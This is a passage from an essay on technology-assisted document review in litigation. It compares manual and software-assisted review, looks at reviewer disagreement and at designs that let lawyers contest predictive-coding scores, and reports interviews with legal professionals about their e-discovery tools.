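| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
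| Football and gambling on it | Waterloo | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was highly significant, but the difference in average recall was not. The teams' reviewers read only 1.9% of the documents on average. On the football topic, which everyone understood, manual reviewers did as well as the software-assisted team.

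A small rate of reviewer error could explain the manual precision of 5% on the prepay request. No team had selected 562,971 of the messages, and the sample included 1,927 of these. Each sampled message therefore represented about 290 others, so each one that a reviewer wrongly marked relevant added about 290 false positives to the estimate. About seventy such errors, a rate of around 4%, would be enough to lower precision to 5%. That rate is unremarkable for a tired reader, but the collection had only about 1,500 relevant messages, so the estimated false positives would far outnumber them.

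Grossman and Cormack say they chose these two teams of the eleven because they seemed most likely to show that technology could beat manual review. Other teams did much worse. On the request about destroying documents, the two teams competing with H5 had recalls of 30.5% and 19.8% and precisions of 7.7% and 16.9%, all below the manual reviewers' figures. The study supports its title's claim that technology-assisted review can beat manual review, but it gives no reason to expect that whichever product a firm buys will do so.

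The researchers had also taken part in the track they were studying. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entries, and Grossman was the topic authority for the request on which H5 competed, so her rulings formed part of the answer key. Only the teams could appeal. The topic authority read a team's argument for changing a mark, but the rules gave the first-pass reviewer no chance to reply, which may have tilted the key slightly towards the teams on debatable documents. Grossman and Cormack point out that teams never appealed a few obvious errors by manual reviewers, which therefore counted as correct and had the opposite effect.

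Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), two lawyers and two consultants, use predictive coding in almost all their own matters, but in *Humans Against the Machines* they object that enthusiasts have exaggerated the result. They argue that no research has shown predictive coding to be better than human review, or safe to use without human training and final review. In their own data, manual review combined with predictive coding achieved a precision of nearly 100%, especially when subject-matter experts did the reading. The models alone missed a substantial share of the documents that lawyers later used as trial exhibits, a weakness that a recall figure alone would not show.

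The details of the 2011 study support their point about final review. A person at Waterloo had read every document that the team produced. The study therefore compared people reading everything with people reading a small selection that software had helped them find, and did not test software deciding alone.

Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that a "material error" called Keeling's results into question, and Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) denied it in *Humans Against the Machines*. The two sides disagree less about the value of a final human check than this exchange suggests. Grossman and Cormack's reply cites a study of their own in which manual screening of predictive coding's results raised precision but lowered recall. The screeners removed irrelevant documents, as Keeling and colleagues would expect, but they also removed some relevant ones.

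### Error or difference of opinion

Both sides of this argument need an answer key, and some people in the field doubted that one could exist. Their evidence was how often reviewers disagree. The usual measure is overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article reanalyses a study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, in which two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The teams agreed on 70% of them, mostly by marking the same ones irrelevant. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 28% relevant.

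The first team's scores depended heavily on the answer key. When a senior litigator settled the disagreements between the two teams, the first team's recall was 77% and its precision 61%. Measured against what the company had originally produced to the government, the same relevance decisions had a recall of 49% and a precision of 20%.

People can disagree about a question that has a right answer, so disagreement over relevance doesn't prove that relevance is a matter of opinion. Grossman and Cormack illustrated this with a game in a 2012 article. They showed eleven people, mostly well-known e-discovery lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked them to judge, without using a ruler, which were taller than they were wide. The players gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although every T's height differed from its width by more than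 5%. Agreement is also a poor sign of accuracy, since two players gave identical answers and both got nine of the 25 wrong.

Grossman and Cormack accept that the game cannot show that relevance has a right answer, as the height of a T does. To test this, they took a random sample of the first-pass marks that topic authorities had reversed in 2009, and judged each document as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable. They judged fewer than 10% to be arguable, and concluded that one of the two lawyers was wrong about each of the others.

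Their earlier article complicates this result because it used different categories. They examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two requests, and judged 65% to be inarguable errors, 4% arguable, and 31% "interpretive", meaning that a reviewer could reasonably have thought the document irrelevant but the topic authority had decided otherwise. One inarguable error was an email about an $80 fantasy football debt, which a reviewer had marked as irrelevant to the request about football and gambling. The interpretive errors included an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full, which counted as a document about destroying documents because it told the employee to delete things. Another was an email from someone leaving early for his stepson's football game, which counted as relevant to the football request.

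The later article judged documents by the request and the written guidelines, so a case that the guidelines settled would count as clear. That is a sensible test of whether reviewers followed instructions, but it doesn't show that the instructions were the only reasonable ones. A different senior lawyer might have excluded the mailbox warnings, and then a reviewer who marked them relevant would have been the one in error. Grossman also judged her own rulings in 160 of the 211 cases, so the low figure for arguable documents is less persuasive than an outsider's would be.

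Even so, the evidence suggests that disagreement is not mostly a matter of opinion. In published reflections that bear their names, the topic authorities reported "many flagrant errors" by the reviewers. A good deal of disagreement comes from inattention, and much of the rest disappears once someone with authority decides what the request covers and tells the reviewers.

### Who should settle a disagreement

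Any careful person who notices an error can correct it, but a difference of opinion needs a decision from somebody entitled to make it. If a reviewer overlooked the word "shredding", a colleague can change the mark and check the rest of that afternoon's work. In the engineer's case, two reviewers may have read the emails about other engineers attentively and still disagree about whether the request covers them. A third reviewer's vote would not settle that. The lawyer who signs has to decide, write the rule down and have the team apply it to every similar email. Unlike the topic authority's decision, hers isn't final, because the engineer's lawyers can take the question to a judge.

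Predictive coding blurs this distinction when several people mark the training documents. Suppose three reviewers each mark an equal share of the emails about other engineers, and two of them consider such emails irrelevant. If the text gives no other way to tell these emails apart, a well-fitted model will score them at about 0.33, since a third of the examples are positive. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software leaves them all out of the folder. It has in effect settled a legal question by majority vote, possibly without the reviewers or the responsible lawyer knowing that there was a question. Occasional slips do less harm. If all three reviewers agree that the emails are relevant but each mismarks one in ten at random, the score is still about 0.9.

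In *Less Is More*, Losey (2013) recommended training the software with fewer reviewers, preferably experts. He drew on his own review of Enron emails, which he had marked fairly consistently, and accepted that larger teams could also do well, though with more difficulty. Using fewer reviewers avoids the accidental vote. But a single reviewer can misread the request consistently, and the mistake is harder to notice when nobody else is there to disagree. Few researchers appear to have measured how much individual reviewers' errors change what a trained model finds, so judgments about the best size for a training team still rest largely on practitioners' experience.

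A tool could keep the disagreements instead of averaging them. It could give two reviewers the same sample of training documents, show them where their marks conflict and ask each for a reason. If one says she missed a line, she corrects her mark. If both stand by their reading, the document goes to the responsible lawyer with both reasons and a list of similar documents. This would add some reading to the review, but the lawyer would be ruling on actual documents, as the topic authorities preferred. She would also learn that her team disagreed about the other engineers before the model had scored 400,000 emails.

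## The proposal for contestable tools, from psychotherapy to law

The proposal to make lawyers' software contestable grew out of work on software for psychotherapists. One such program, CORE-MI, scores counsellors on motivational interviewing, a therapy that helps clients, often people with addictions, find their own reasons to change. The counsellor records a session, and the program transcribes it, labels the counsellor's statements and produces a report card.

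### A report card for counsellors

CORE-MI's developers trained it much as a legal team trains predictive coding. They had 1,825 recorded sessions, 356 of them coded in detail, according to Atkins's *Automated reporting on therapist's fidelity to motivational interviewing*. Psychology experts labelled the 300,000 statements in those 356 sessions by how closely they matched the therapy's techniques, according to Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018). The model learned from those labels how to score new sessions. By 2018 a university training clinic and a network of opioid treatment centres were using CORE-MI.

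The report card counts statements that fit the method, such as open questions, and statements that don't, such as unsolicited advice. *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018) lists four scores alongside these counts. "Adherence" is the ratio of fitting to unfitting statements, "spirit" rates how supportive the counsellor was, "empathy" rates how hard she tried to understand the client's point of view, and "fidelity" combines the other measures.

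These scores contain judgements about what good counselling is. Suppose a client asks what to do and the counsellor says, "You could ring your sister tonight." If the program wrongly labels this as unsolicited advice, the mistake carries into the count, then the ratio, then the fidelity score. A supervisor who reads only the fidelity score will not know that the remark affected it.

Tad Hirsch, a professor of design, and four co-authors responded to this kind of problem in *Designing Contestability* (2017). They worried that managers might use CORE-MI as a "blunt assessment tool", to the detriment of therapists and patients. Kluttz and colleagues condense their recommendations into three principles:

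1. Developers should introduce the software in phases, starting with expert users in places that encourage feedback, and improve its accuracy at each phase.
2. Users should be able to take an overall score apart and trace it "all the way down" to the evidence. The counsellor could then go from her fidelity score to the count of unsolicited advice, and from there to the remark about the sister.
3. Users should be able to ask questions and record disagreements, and the system should monitor itself for harm that shows up only in aggregate. If the transcription handled one regional accent badly, for example, each low score would look like a bad session, but twenty disputes from counsellors with that accent would look like a fault in the software.

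In the 2018 study, ten novice and eleven experienced counsellors each conducted a mock session, received a report card from the software and gave an interview about it. Hirsch and colleagues found that novices seemed willing to accept the evaluation because they thought it objective. Experienced counsellors seemed more likely to question a score that did not match their own view of the session. One therapist remarked, "It's hard to argue with a computer." Hirsch thought favourable news coverage of artificial intelligence might explain the high trust, and he urged therapists to speak up when they disagreed. Northeastern University reports that the model was about 90% accurate compared with a human expert, so therapists would still have reason to dispute some scores.

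All 21 participants thought the software could support feedback and supervision, and its report cards led 18 to reflect on their technique. Four worried that employers might misuse it, and some had trouble interpreting the measures. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*, a review of such tools, describes what appear to be the same 21 participants, who recorded ten-minute practice sessions. More than 80% found the software easy to use and intended to adopt it.

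This is a small study of attitudes. The sessions were practice, so a low score probably had no consequences for anyone, and the researchers did not insert wrong scores to test who would notice. The experienced counsellors may have been right when they questioned a score, or they may have overrated their own work. The difference between the groups is still awkward, because participants valued the software particularly for training, and trainees seemed the least inclined to dispute its scores. Their equivalent in a law firm would be the junior associate who does most of the marking.

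A counsellor also has an advantage over a lawyer when she disputes a score, because she was in the session and can compare the report card with her memory of it. The company's lawyer cannot make that comparison for an email she has never opened.

### Why the challenge should happen inside the tool

Kluttz and colleagues applied the idea in a 2019 draft to software that advises doctors, and in their 2020 chapter to predictive coding. Their argument starts from three differences between predictive models and older software for experts.

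Engineers wrote the rules in the older programs, ideally after learning them from specialists. A rule might read, "If the head of personnel received the email and it names the plaintiff, mark it relevant." A lawyer could read that rule and object to it. A predictive model derives its rules from data, so it can count the word "list" against relevance even though nobody at the company wrote that rule.

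The derived rules can also be hard to read. Logistic regression is among the easier models to understand, since the lawyer could look up the weight on "list". Neural networks, and ensembles that combine many models, have no such simple set of weights, so experts who use them have to infer the reasoning by comparing inputs with outputs.

Finally, a model's behaviour can vary from case to case and change over time. Change over time matters less in a train-then-classify review, where the scores stay fixed once training ends. In a program that keeps learning, the brake email might score 0.38 on Monday and 0.52 on Thursday, and an objection to Monday's reasoning might no longer apply.

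Kluttz and colleagues argue that more transparency would not solve these problems, because people cannot understand how some algorithms work even with full access to the code and data. They also find that machine learning raises difficulties for all four of Miller's features of human explanations. A model finds correlations, so a causal explanation can show why it produced a score but not why an email is relevant. A good explanation is selective, but a model may use 500 features, and the ones that matter may differ between cases. Explanation is also a social act that passes knowledge to somebody, and the mathematical form of some models makes that very hard. Contrastive explanations, which show why the model chose one answer over another, suit classification software better than causal ones, but they are hard to give for the same reason.

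Kluttz and colleagues then suggest that the knowledge may have to pass the other way, from the person to the machine. The brake email shows why this could matter. The lawyer can find out that "our friend" is the engineer, perhaps by asking the production manager. The model has only the words of the emails and the marks on the training set, so even a perfect account of its reasoning would omit this fact.

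She therefore needs a way to put it in, and Kluttz and colleagues want the software to provide one. They object that approaches based on explanation leave challenges to be made elsewhere, in an exception procedure or an appeal. For the company's lawyer, that might mean a call to the vendor, a meeting with the review manager or, months later, a motion from the engineer's lawyers. Those routes are slower and usually deal with a result that is already fixed. An objection inside the tool could change the scores of similar emails before she signs anything. Kluttz and colleagues expect this to reduce reliance on "retrospective, case-specific, and costly legal remedies". They also think lawyers would learn about the system by using it. They find a similar preference for human judgement in an American law that exempts some clinical software from device approval if doctors can review the basis of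 its advice.

They sum up by writing that contestability "allows professionals, not just data, to train systems". For predictive coding, this summary overstates what is new, because lawyers have always trained it by marking documents. It also understates what the proposal adds, which would let lawyers revisit those marks during the review and change things that marking doesn't affect, such as the cut-off or the weight on a word.

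### Disputing the brake email

Kluttz and colleagues list several techniques that already exist or are in development. To see what they would do for a lawyer, suppose she has opened the brake email, which still scores 0.38 against a cut-off of 0.5, and believes the program is wrong.

Kluttz and colleagues ask, at a minimum, for thresholds that professionals set and can see. A tool might meet this demand by leaving the cut-off blank until the lawyer enters a number, then showing it on every results page with her name, the date and the count of emails on each side. Moving the cut-off changes what happens to every email between the old value and the new one, but she cannot use it to separate the brake email from a message about tyre stocks, because both score 0.38. She might also enter 0.5 because it looks neutral, and so adopt the vendor's default. A sample of the emails just below the cut-off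 would give her a better basis for choosing.

**What-if tests.** Google's What-If Tool lets people alter the data and see how a model's output changes. The lawyer could edit a copy of the brake email and replace "friend" with the engineer's surname. If the surname has a weight of 1.4, the total rises from −0.5 to 0.9 and the score from 0.38 to 0.71. She learns that the program would have selected the email if the manager had named the engineer, and that it may miss other emails that avoid the name. The original email still scores 0.38. The same kind of tool can show how changes to a dataset affect the trained model. She could re-mark the twelve emails about other engineers and see which scores would change before deciding whether to keep the new marks.

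In the research that Kluttz and colleagues cite, a user makes a "why" query to find out why a system is requesting a particular piece of information. If the program chooses its own training documents, the lawyer could ask why it has sent her this email to mark, and learn that the model's prediction for it is uncertain. A user makes a "why not" query to find out why the system did not give a certain result. The lawyer could ask why the brake email isn't in the folder, and read that "spring" and "list" lowered its total score by 1.5 and that the engineer's name is missing.

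Neither query changes anything, and the answer could lead her to the wrong repair. If she reversed her correct marks on the emails about stock lists, the brake email's score would rise, but so would the scores of all the emails about stock. The training set lacks examples of lists of people.

The answer may also not be what a lawyer means by a reason. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) cites research in which lawyers expected an explainable AI tool to support its conclusions with citations and relevant facts. Such a lawyer would want an explanation that the email answers the request because it discusses the plaintiff's dismissal, with a reference to the testimony about the spring list. Many high-performing systems cannot provide this. Lawyers and computer scientists also use basic terms in conflicting ways. Some legal scholars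 call a model "interpretable" only if people can follow it directly, while some computer scientists use "interpretable machine learning" for explanations that another program produces afterwards.

**Local explanations.** For a model whose weights she cannot read, the lawyer could use LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME makes many copies of the email with different words deleted, gets the model's score for each copy, and looks for a simple formula that reproduces those scores. More precisely, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

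$$L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model that needs explaining, $L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces its scores, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies that are close to the original email, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short. With the invented weights used earlier for the brake email, some of the copies would score as follows.

| Words deleted | Score |
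|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| "list" | 0.60 |
| "spring" | 0.52 |
| "spring" and "list" | 0.73 |
| "talk" | 0.35 |
| "friend" | 0.38 |
| "brake" | 0.07 |

The lawyer would see that "brake" counts most in favour of the email and "list" most against it, while "friend", the word that matters most to her, makes no difference. This is useful, but LIME only displays it. The explanation also applies only to emails much like this one, and LIME produces a tidy list of words whether the score is right or wrong.

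**Representative examples.** An extension called SP-LIME picks a small set of documents to explain that together illustrate how the model generally behaves. Suppose it shows the lawyer ten emails, and in four of them "list" is the word that counts most against relevance. Three are about stock and the fourth is a list of candidates for redundancy. She might then wonder about other lists of people before she has seen the brake email. This is an advantage over a "why not" query, which starts from a document she already suspects. But an oddly worded email is unlikely to be among the ten, because SP-LIME selects typical documents. Kluttz and colleagues also acknowledge that LIME and SP-LIME only provide information, and would have to be built into an interactive program to support the kind of exploration they want.

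**Interaction during training.** Here the lawyer changes the model. Some researchers let users refine a model repeatedly while they are building it, and others let experts work with a finished one. In the simplest version, she marks the brake email as relevant and the program refits the model. With 2,000 training documents, one more mark might move the weight on "list" from −0.90 to −0.88, and the email's score would still be 0.38. To change the score, she would need to mark more examples like it, and a good tool would help her find them.

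She might instead tell the program directly which words matter. Kluttz and colleagues cite research by Micallef and others which found that asking people about the relevance of a model's features improved predictions on small datasets. If the lawyer set the weight on "list" to zero, the brake email's score would rise to 0.60, but the score of every other email containing the word would rise too. Any email that contained it once and had scored above about 0.29 would now pass the cut-off, so she should run a what-if test first.

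**Recorded disagreement** comes from Hirsch's third principle. The lawyer attaches a note to the email: "'Our friend' is the plaintiff, and this is about who goes on the dismissal list." The program stores it with her name, the date and the score. The note does not change the score unless the developer has linked it to something else, such as retraining or referral to a senior lawyer. Notes become more useful as they accumulate. If thirty out of forty objections concern emails that refer to people by nicknames, the team has found a general weakness that a single objection would not reveal. Some lawyers may hesitate to write these notes, though, because the other side would want to see a record of relevant emails that the software missed.

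The lawyer can change the outcome by adjusting the threshold or the training, or by recording a disagreement if the tool acts on it. The other features help her decide what to change.

Most of them also assume that she has found the brake email, which is one of 391,000 below the cut-off. Even excellent controls for disputing a document are little help if she never opens it. Suppose eleven similar emails are also below the cut-off. If she reads a random 500 of the excluded emails, her chance of seeing even one of the twelve is about 1.5%.

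### Alfrink's framework

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) partly answers this problem as part of a broader catalogue of features. The paper reviews journal articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021 and groups the system properties they recommend for contestability into five features.

| Feature | Who uses or provides it | A version for the dismissal case |
|---|---|---|
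| Built-in safeguards | Developers | A second model scores every email, and large differences go to the lawyer |
| Interactive control | Mainly the people operating the system | The lawyer overrides the 0.38, and her correction goes back into the training |
| Explanations | Mainly the people affected, sometimes operators | The program keeps the model, settings and reasons behind the 0.38 |
| Requests for human review | The people affected, and others acting for them | The engineer's lawyers ask someone to reread the emails about lists |
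| Tools for scrutiny | The people affected and third parties | The company documents how it trained and tested the model |

The framework mainly concerns people affected by automated decisions, so it covers the appeals of the engineer's lawyers as well as the objections of the company's lawyer. Only interactive control is primarily for the system's operator. It includes overriding a result, feeding the correction back into training and adding context the system lacked, and it overlaps most with Kluttz and colleagues' list. This overlap is weak evidence that the features are the right ones, because Alfrink and colleagues drew on Hirsch's 2017 paper and work by Kluttz and Mulligan.

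The second model is more of an addition. Alfrink and colleagues describe passing decisions through a separate automated system, outside the organisation that made them, and having a human review any decision on which the two systems disagree. In the dismissal case, the second model might look at phrases instead of single words and give the brake email 0.70. The gap from the first model's 0.38 would bring the email to the lawyer's attention even if she had suspected nothing. This would be one way to make appeals depend less on the participants' initiative, as the organisers of the TREC Legal Track wanted. It would fail where both models make the same mistake, which is quite likely if they learn from the same marks.

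Alfrink and colleagues also point out that putting a person at the end of the process may not be enough. She needs the authority to change the result and must be able to base her decision on more than the system's output. A junior reviewer who sees the score and the three most important words is poorly placed to do either, and the lawyer who can phone the production manager is better placed. Human intervention can also make results worse, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing the performance of the automated process with that of the human-controlled one.

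In this framework, explanations should include a justification. "List" accounts for part of the 0.38, but the lawyer may also need to show why 0.5 was a sensible cut-off for a case about a dismissal. Because people may ask about a result months later, the system should keep a record of the model, inputs and decision rules it used.

The framework also has six practices for the organisations that build and run these systems: safeguards before development begins, open argument about modelling choices, quality checks before release, further checks afterwards, training and other measures to reduce risk, and oversight by third parties. The argument about modelling choices, which Alfrink and colleagues call "agonistic", would involve the people affected while the design can still change. In litigation, lawyers for both sides might argue, before anyone trains the model, over whether emails about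 other engineers count. Alfrink and colleagues present the framework as preliminary, to be tested later in particular applications.

### Delacroix on lawyers' responsibility

So far, the case for contestability has mostly been that it would improve decisions. In *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, Delacroix (2018) gives a reason to keep lawyers engaged that would hold even if software were more reliable than they are.

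She is replying to Richard and Daniel Susskind's book *The Future of the Professions*. The Susskinds argue that the professions are failing because most people cannot afford good advice, and that people primarily need a reliable outcome. They consider some loss in the moral character of professional work "a price worth paying" if technology can provide expertise much more cheaply.

Delacroix answers that people also need reliable experts outside the professions. A climber depends on a mountain guide for her life, though guiding isn't considered a profession. People who need a lawyer are often vulnerable in another way. Someone accused of murder, or going through a divorce, can lose the sense of having any say in who he is, and a lawyer who treats him as a case file can make that worse. For Delacroix, moral equality is at stake, the idea that people have equal worth whatever their status.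 She therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to automate lawyers' work wholesale.

She has no objection to automating parking fines. Her example of a harder case is an app that helps people who have lost their jobs claim severance pay. She thinks it would be good to have but would fail its users in many ways unless it also referred them to employment lawyers and other support. The engineer could use such an app and never find out that he might have a claim about the brake.

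For lawyers' own software, Delacroix wants designs that counteract routine and draw attention to matters at the edge of the immediate question. She also expects lawyers to be tempted to "pass the moral buck", because legal problems often require value judgements and it is a relief to leave these to a system that avoids ambiguity. She cites experiments on over-reliance in support of this worry, and recommends interactive machine learning, in which users regularly give input and monitor what the system has learned from it.

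The emails about other engineers fit this description well. Whether the request covers them is an uncomfortable question for the company's lawyer, because they may help the engineer. If the program gives them low scores, she can leave them out without having decided to. A design along Delacroix's lines would show her several of them again and have her decide whether the request covers the group. It might also show her that two other engineers who reported faults left within a year. This could give her a reason to object, whereas most of Kluttz and colleagues' features help a lawyer who already has an objection.

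But Delacroix's argument from vulnerability doesn't fit document review well. The company's lawyer represents a corporation, which has no sense of self to lose. The vulnerable person in this lawsuit is the engineer, who is on the other side. The company's lawyer owes him an honest search under the discovery rules. That duty is a good reason to want a contestable tool, but a different one from Delacroix's. Her argument applies much better to the software that the engineer's own lawyer uses to interview and advise him.

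The Susskinds' concern about cost also remains. If a lawyer takes six minutes to examine and dispute a score and charges $300 an hour, 200 disputes would cost her client $6,000. A manufacturer could easily pay that, but a dismissed engineer might not be able to.

### The evidence for these features

Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques to deploy", but they cite encouraging results from other fields. When researchers showed Facebook users how an algorithm was selecting their news feed, the users later engaged with it differently. Drivers of electric cars were less anxious when the display showed the remaining range as a gradient that made the uncertainty visible, rather than as a single figure. The experiments closest to document review are those by Stumpf and others, in which explanations helped people understand a learning system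 and give it useful feedback.

These studies make it plausible that lawyers would understand their tools better and use them more actively. They provide less evidence that the lawyers would make better decisions. In 2020, Kluttz and colleagues found the research on whether explanations improve decisions "not conclusive". Researchers had shown people confidence scores, full lists of the important inputs or shorter selections, and decisions improved in some studies and got worse in others. These mixed results support Kluttz and colleagues' view that explanation alone is not enough, but they are also a problem for their own list, because what-if tests, "why not" queries, LIME and SP-LIME are all ways of explaining a model.

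Kluttz and colleagues did not test any of the features on lawyers, and they expect the right information and controls to depend on the field and the context. Researchers have since interviewed lawyers about what they want from these tools. Mansi and Riedl recommend designing with lawyers from the start, but warn that lawyers' training could distort the results. Law schools teach students to spot legally problematic details, so lawyers who see a prototype may focus on details of the screen and pay too little attention to how people would use the system.

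Researchers could test the features described here directly with a simple experiment. They would first identify fifty relevant emails that a trained model had scored too low, then give two groups of lawyers the same model and collection. One group would have the features and the other an ordinary review screen. The researchers would measure how many of the fifty emails each group recovered, how long it took, and how many correct scores it made wrong. A group that recovered thirty emails but pushed forty other relevant ones below the cut-off would have corrected many of the model's errors and still made the production worse.

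## What lawyers ask of their e-discovery tools

What-if tests and "why not" queries are useful only to lawyers who want to question their software, and interviews with American legal professionals suggest that many do not. Deirdre Mulligan, who helped write the proposal for contestable tools, worked on both main studies.

Mulligan and Kluttz (2019), in *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, interviewed people at companies that develop and sell e-discovery systems, and legal professionals who decide whether and how to use them. They argued that lawyers should not be "relatively passive recipients of system wisdom". Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Who needs imagination?*, reported on 20 interviews with professionals who design, use or buy these systems, and on 15 hours of training videos. They refer readers to the earlier project's journal article, *Automated Decision Support Technologies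 and the Legal Profession*, for details of their method. So the two sets of interviews probably overlap, and the second study is not independent confirmation of the first.

### Little interest in how the software works

Lurie and Mulligan found that their interviewees knew little about the algorithms in these systems and had little interest in finding out. A consultant told them that as soon as something is software, "nobody questions it". A senior partner described other people's attitude as "oh, it's AI. It's magic." Many interviewees had put themselves forward or been recommended as leaders in the use of TAR, yet first suggested that the researchers talk to someone else at their firm. Some turned out to know a good deal once they started talking.

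The training videos gave a similar impression. Relativity, the industry leader, spends about three quarters of its main video on navigating the interface rather than on how the software works or where it fails. Craig Ball, who creates training materials on TAR, recalls a colleague saying she didn't need to know how planes stay up to fly on one. Ball agrees about passengers but says pilots do need to know.

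Twenty interviews are weak evidence about a whole profession. Some interviewees designed the systems rather than using them on cases, and Lurie and Mulligan don't count how many people held each view. A training video meant to teach people how to operate the software will naturally spend most of its time on that. Many interviewees were also leaders in the technology, and it is hard to know how this affects the findings. They should be more curious than the average lawyer, which makes their indifference more striking, but people who have built a career on TAR may have less reason to doubt it. All the interviews took place before law firms began using large language models to review documents.

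Other writers describe lawyers as more suspicious. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, report "a creeping sense of anxiety" among lawyers about the lack of transparency. *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019), written by practitioners who use predictive coding for clients, describes lawyers who regard the technique as a "black box". Lurie and Mulligan write of "relatively uncritical adoption", but Grossman and Cormack called adoption "remarkably slow" in a 2016 article quoted by the National Law Review. The TREC Legal Track began because a litigator wanted independent tests of search methods, although Delgado and colleagues add that the computer scientists had to temper the legal experts' overly optimistic view of the newer techniques.

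These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a lawyer can feel uneasy about a black-box tool, avoid it for years, and still not ask how it works once a client insists on it.

### Specialists, clients and vendors

Lurie and Mulligan offer three possible explanations for lawyers' lack of curiosity, for further research to explore. One is that lawyers have handed the technical work to new specialists. Some, whom they call "algorithmic brokers", advise firms on which tools to buy. Others, "algorithmic articulators", fit the tools into daily work and deal with their failures. One interviewee described sitting at the back of the courtroom, whispering in her client's ear and testifying as an expert witness. Another said that attorneys lack the competence for work that combines computer science, statistics and linguistics.

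But some of this work is legal. One specialist said discovery can be won or lost in the negotiation over its scope, including the search terms and the measure of accuracy, and called this "very much a consulting kind of thing". Those negotiations determine much of what counts as relevant and how much searching is proportionate.

The lawyers may also be unable to check the specialists. One interviewee claimed that his firm had almost never seen a statistical protocol that could survive "even rudimentary scrutiny", and that people debated precision and recall in court when nobody in the room understood them. His firm sells the expertise he described as missing, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat.

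The market is the second explanation. Vendors increasingly have their own contracts with law firms' corporate clients, and one interviewee said that the client chooses the review platform. E-discovery software often comes in a larger package that has to fit the client's existing systems. Interviewees also described general counsel who had to show their boards a percentage saving, and law firms that wanted new technology mainly for marketing. According to a consultant, the order to adopt new technology sometimes comes from a senior partner who has heard a good speaker at a conference, and the people who must carry it out don't know where to start.

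Suppose a company bought its review program two years ago along with its document storage, and its lawyer first heard of the program when she took the case. She can ask how the program chose its cut-off, but she can't switch to another program. If the company has just told its board about the savings, it won't welcome her finding a fault that takes another month to fix. One interviewee who worked for a service provider said that lawyers "should know what our process is" because their names go on the documents. The interviewee also wanted a clearer separation of roles so that the law firm wouldn't come in and work in its usual way.

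### Mistakes that come to light

The third explanation is that discovery rules protect lawyers from the mistakes people notice. Suppose the company's lawyer accidentally hands over a memo containing legal advice about the dismissal. The company could lose its privilege in the memo, and the engineer's lawyers could then use it. Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal court order that a disclosure in the lawsuit does not waive the privilege. The two sides usually negotiate the terms beforehand in a claw-back agreement. The company can then demand the memo back, although the engineer's lawyers will still know what they read.

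Lurie and Mulligan say that parties generally negotiate such agreements in cases involving TAR. The lawyers they interviewed most wanted to discuss the failure of accidental disclosure, and were mostly unconcerned about relevant documents the software had missed. Their routine checks of the software's selection were almost exclusively of documents they were about to produce. They might read everything from a few top executives, or take a sample.

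The likely reason is that a lawyer hears about one kind of mistake far more often than the other. Suppose a review lets through five privileged memos and misses 1,000 relevant emails. The other side reads what it receives, so she will probably learn of all five memos. She will learn of a missed email only if a witness mentions it or a copy turns up somewhere else. If that happens to one in 500, she will hear about two of them, and she could reasonably conclude that the software's main weakness is privilege. The mistakes also hurt different people, since the memo damages her client and a missed email usually damages the engineer. The company would have been worse off if the program had found the brake email.

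A claw-back agreement also limits the harm from the leaked memos, so she has little reason to investigate the program. The other side may not press her either, because judges tend to let the producing party choose its own method, and the interviewees trusted their peers and were reluctant to interfere with how opponents searched.

One interviewee did see a personal risk, though Lurie and Mulligan treat this worry as an exception. A senior lawyer can blame a contract attorney who misses a document, but, the interviewee said, "I could not blame the software." Kluttz and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

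### The case for relying on specialists

This could be a sensible division of labour. Lawyers rely on accountants to value a business and on engineers to explain why a brake failed, and this isn't seen as a lack of curiosity. A trained statistician will probably design a better validation sample than a litigator who has read a guide to sampling.

Lurie and Mulligan acknowledge that lawyers have more control than most people who work with algorithms. Low-wage workers often don't know what measures a system uses to assign or judge their work. Lawyers supply the examples that train the model, can look up its prediction for any document, and can change the inputs to see what happens, and the software isn't used to evaluate them. They may already understand their tools as well as they need to.

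Lurie and Mulligan answer that this control gives lawyers a false sense that they understand the system. People with such "illusions of control" make less effort to find out how it works. Lurie and Mulligan did not report testing what their interviewees understood, so this is an interpretation rather than a finding. But the dismissal case illustrates how the illusion could arise. The lawyer has marked 2,000 training documents and can open any of the 400,000 scores, but neither shows her that the program deleted "our" from the brake email as a stop word. She also won't look at every prediction, because that would take about 1,100 hours at ten seconds each.

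The comparison with accountants also gives the specialists too much credit. An accountant who values a business is not usually trying to sell it, whereas Lurie and Mulligan's interviewees relied heavily on information from vendors, who were selling the tools. Some also relied on their firm's technical staff to evaluate the tools, but were not clear how the staff did so. *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* reports that Brown's worry about lawyers' reliance on outside advisers also appears in the 2019 journal article.

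A lawyer can reasonably rely on a specialist to calculate a sample size. But the specialist may not recognise that deciding whether emails about other engineers are relevant is a legal question. The lawyer can answer it without understanding the algorithm, but somebody has to bring it back to her.

### Public defenders and forensic software

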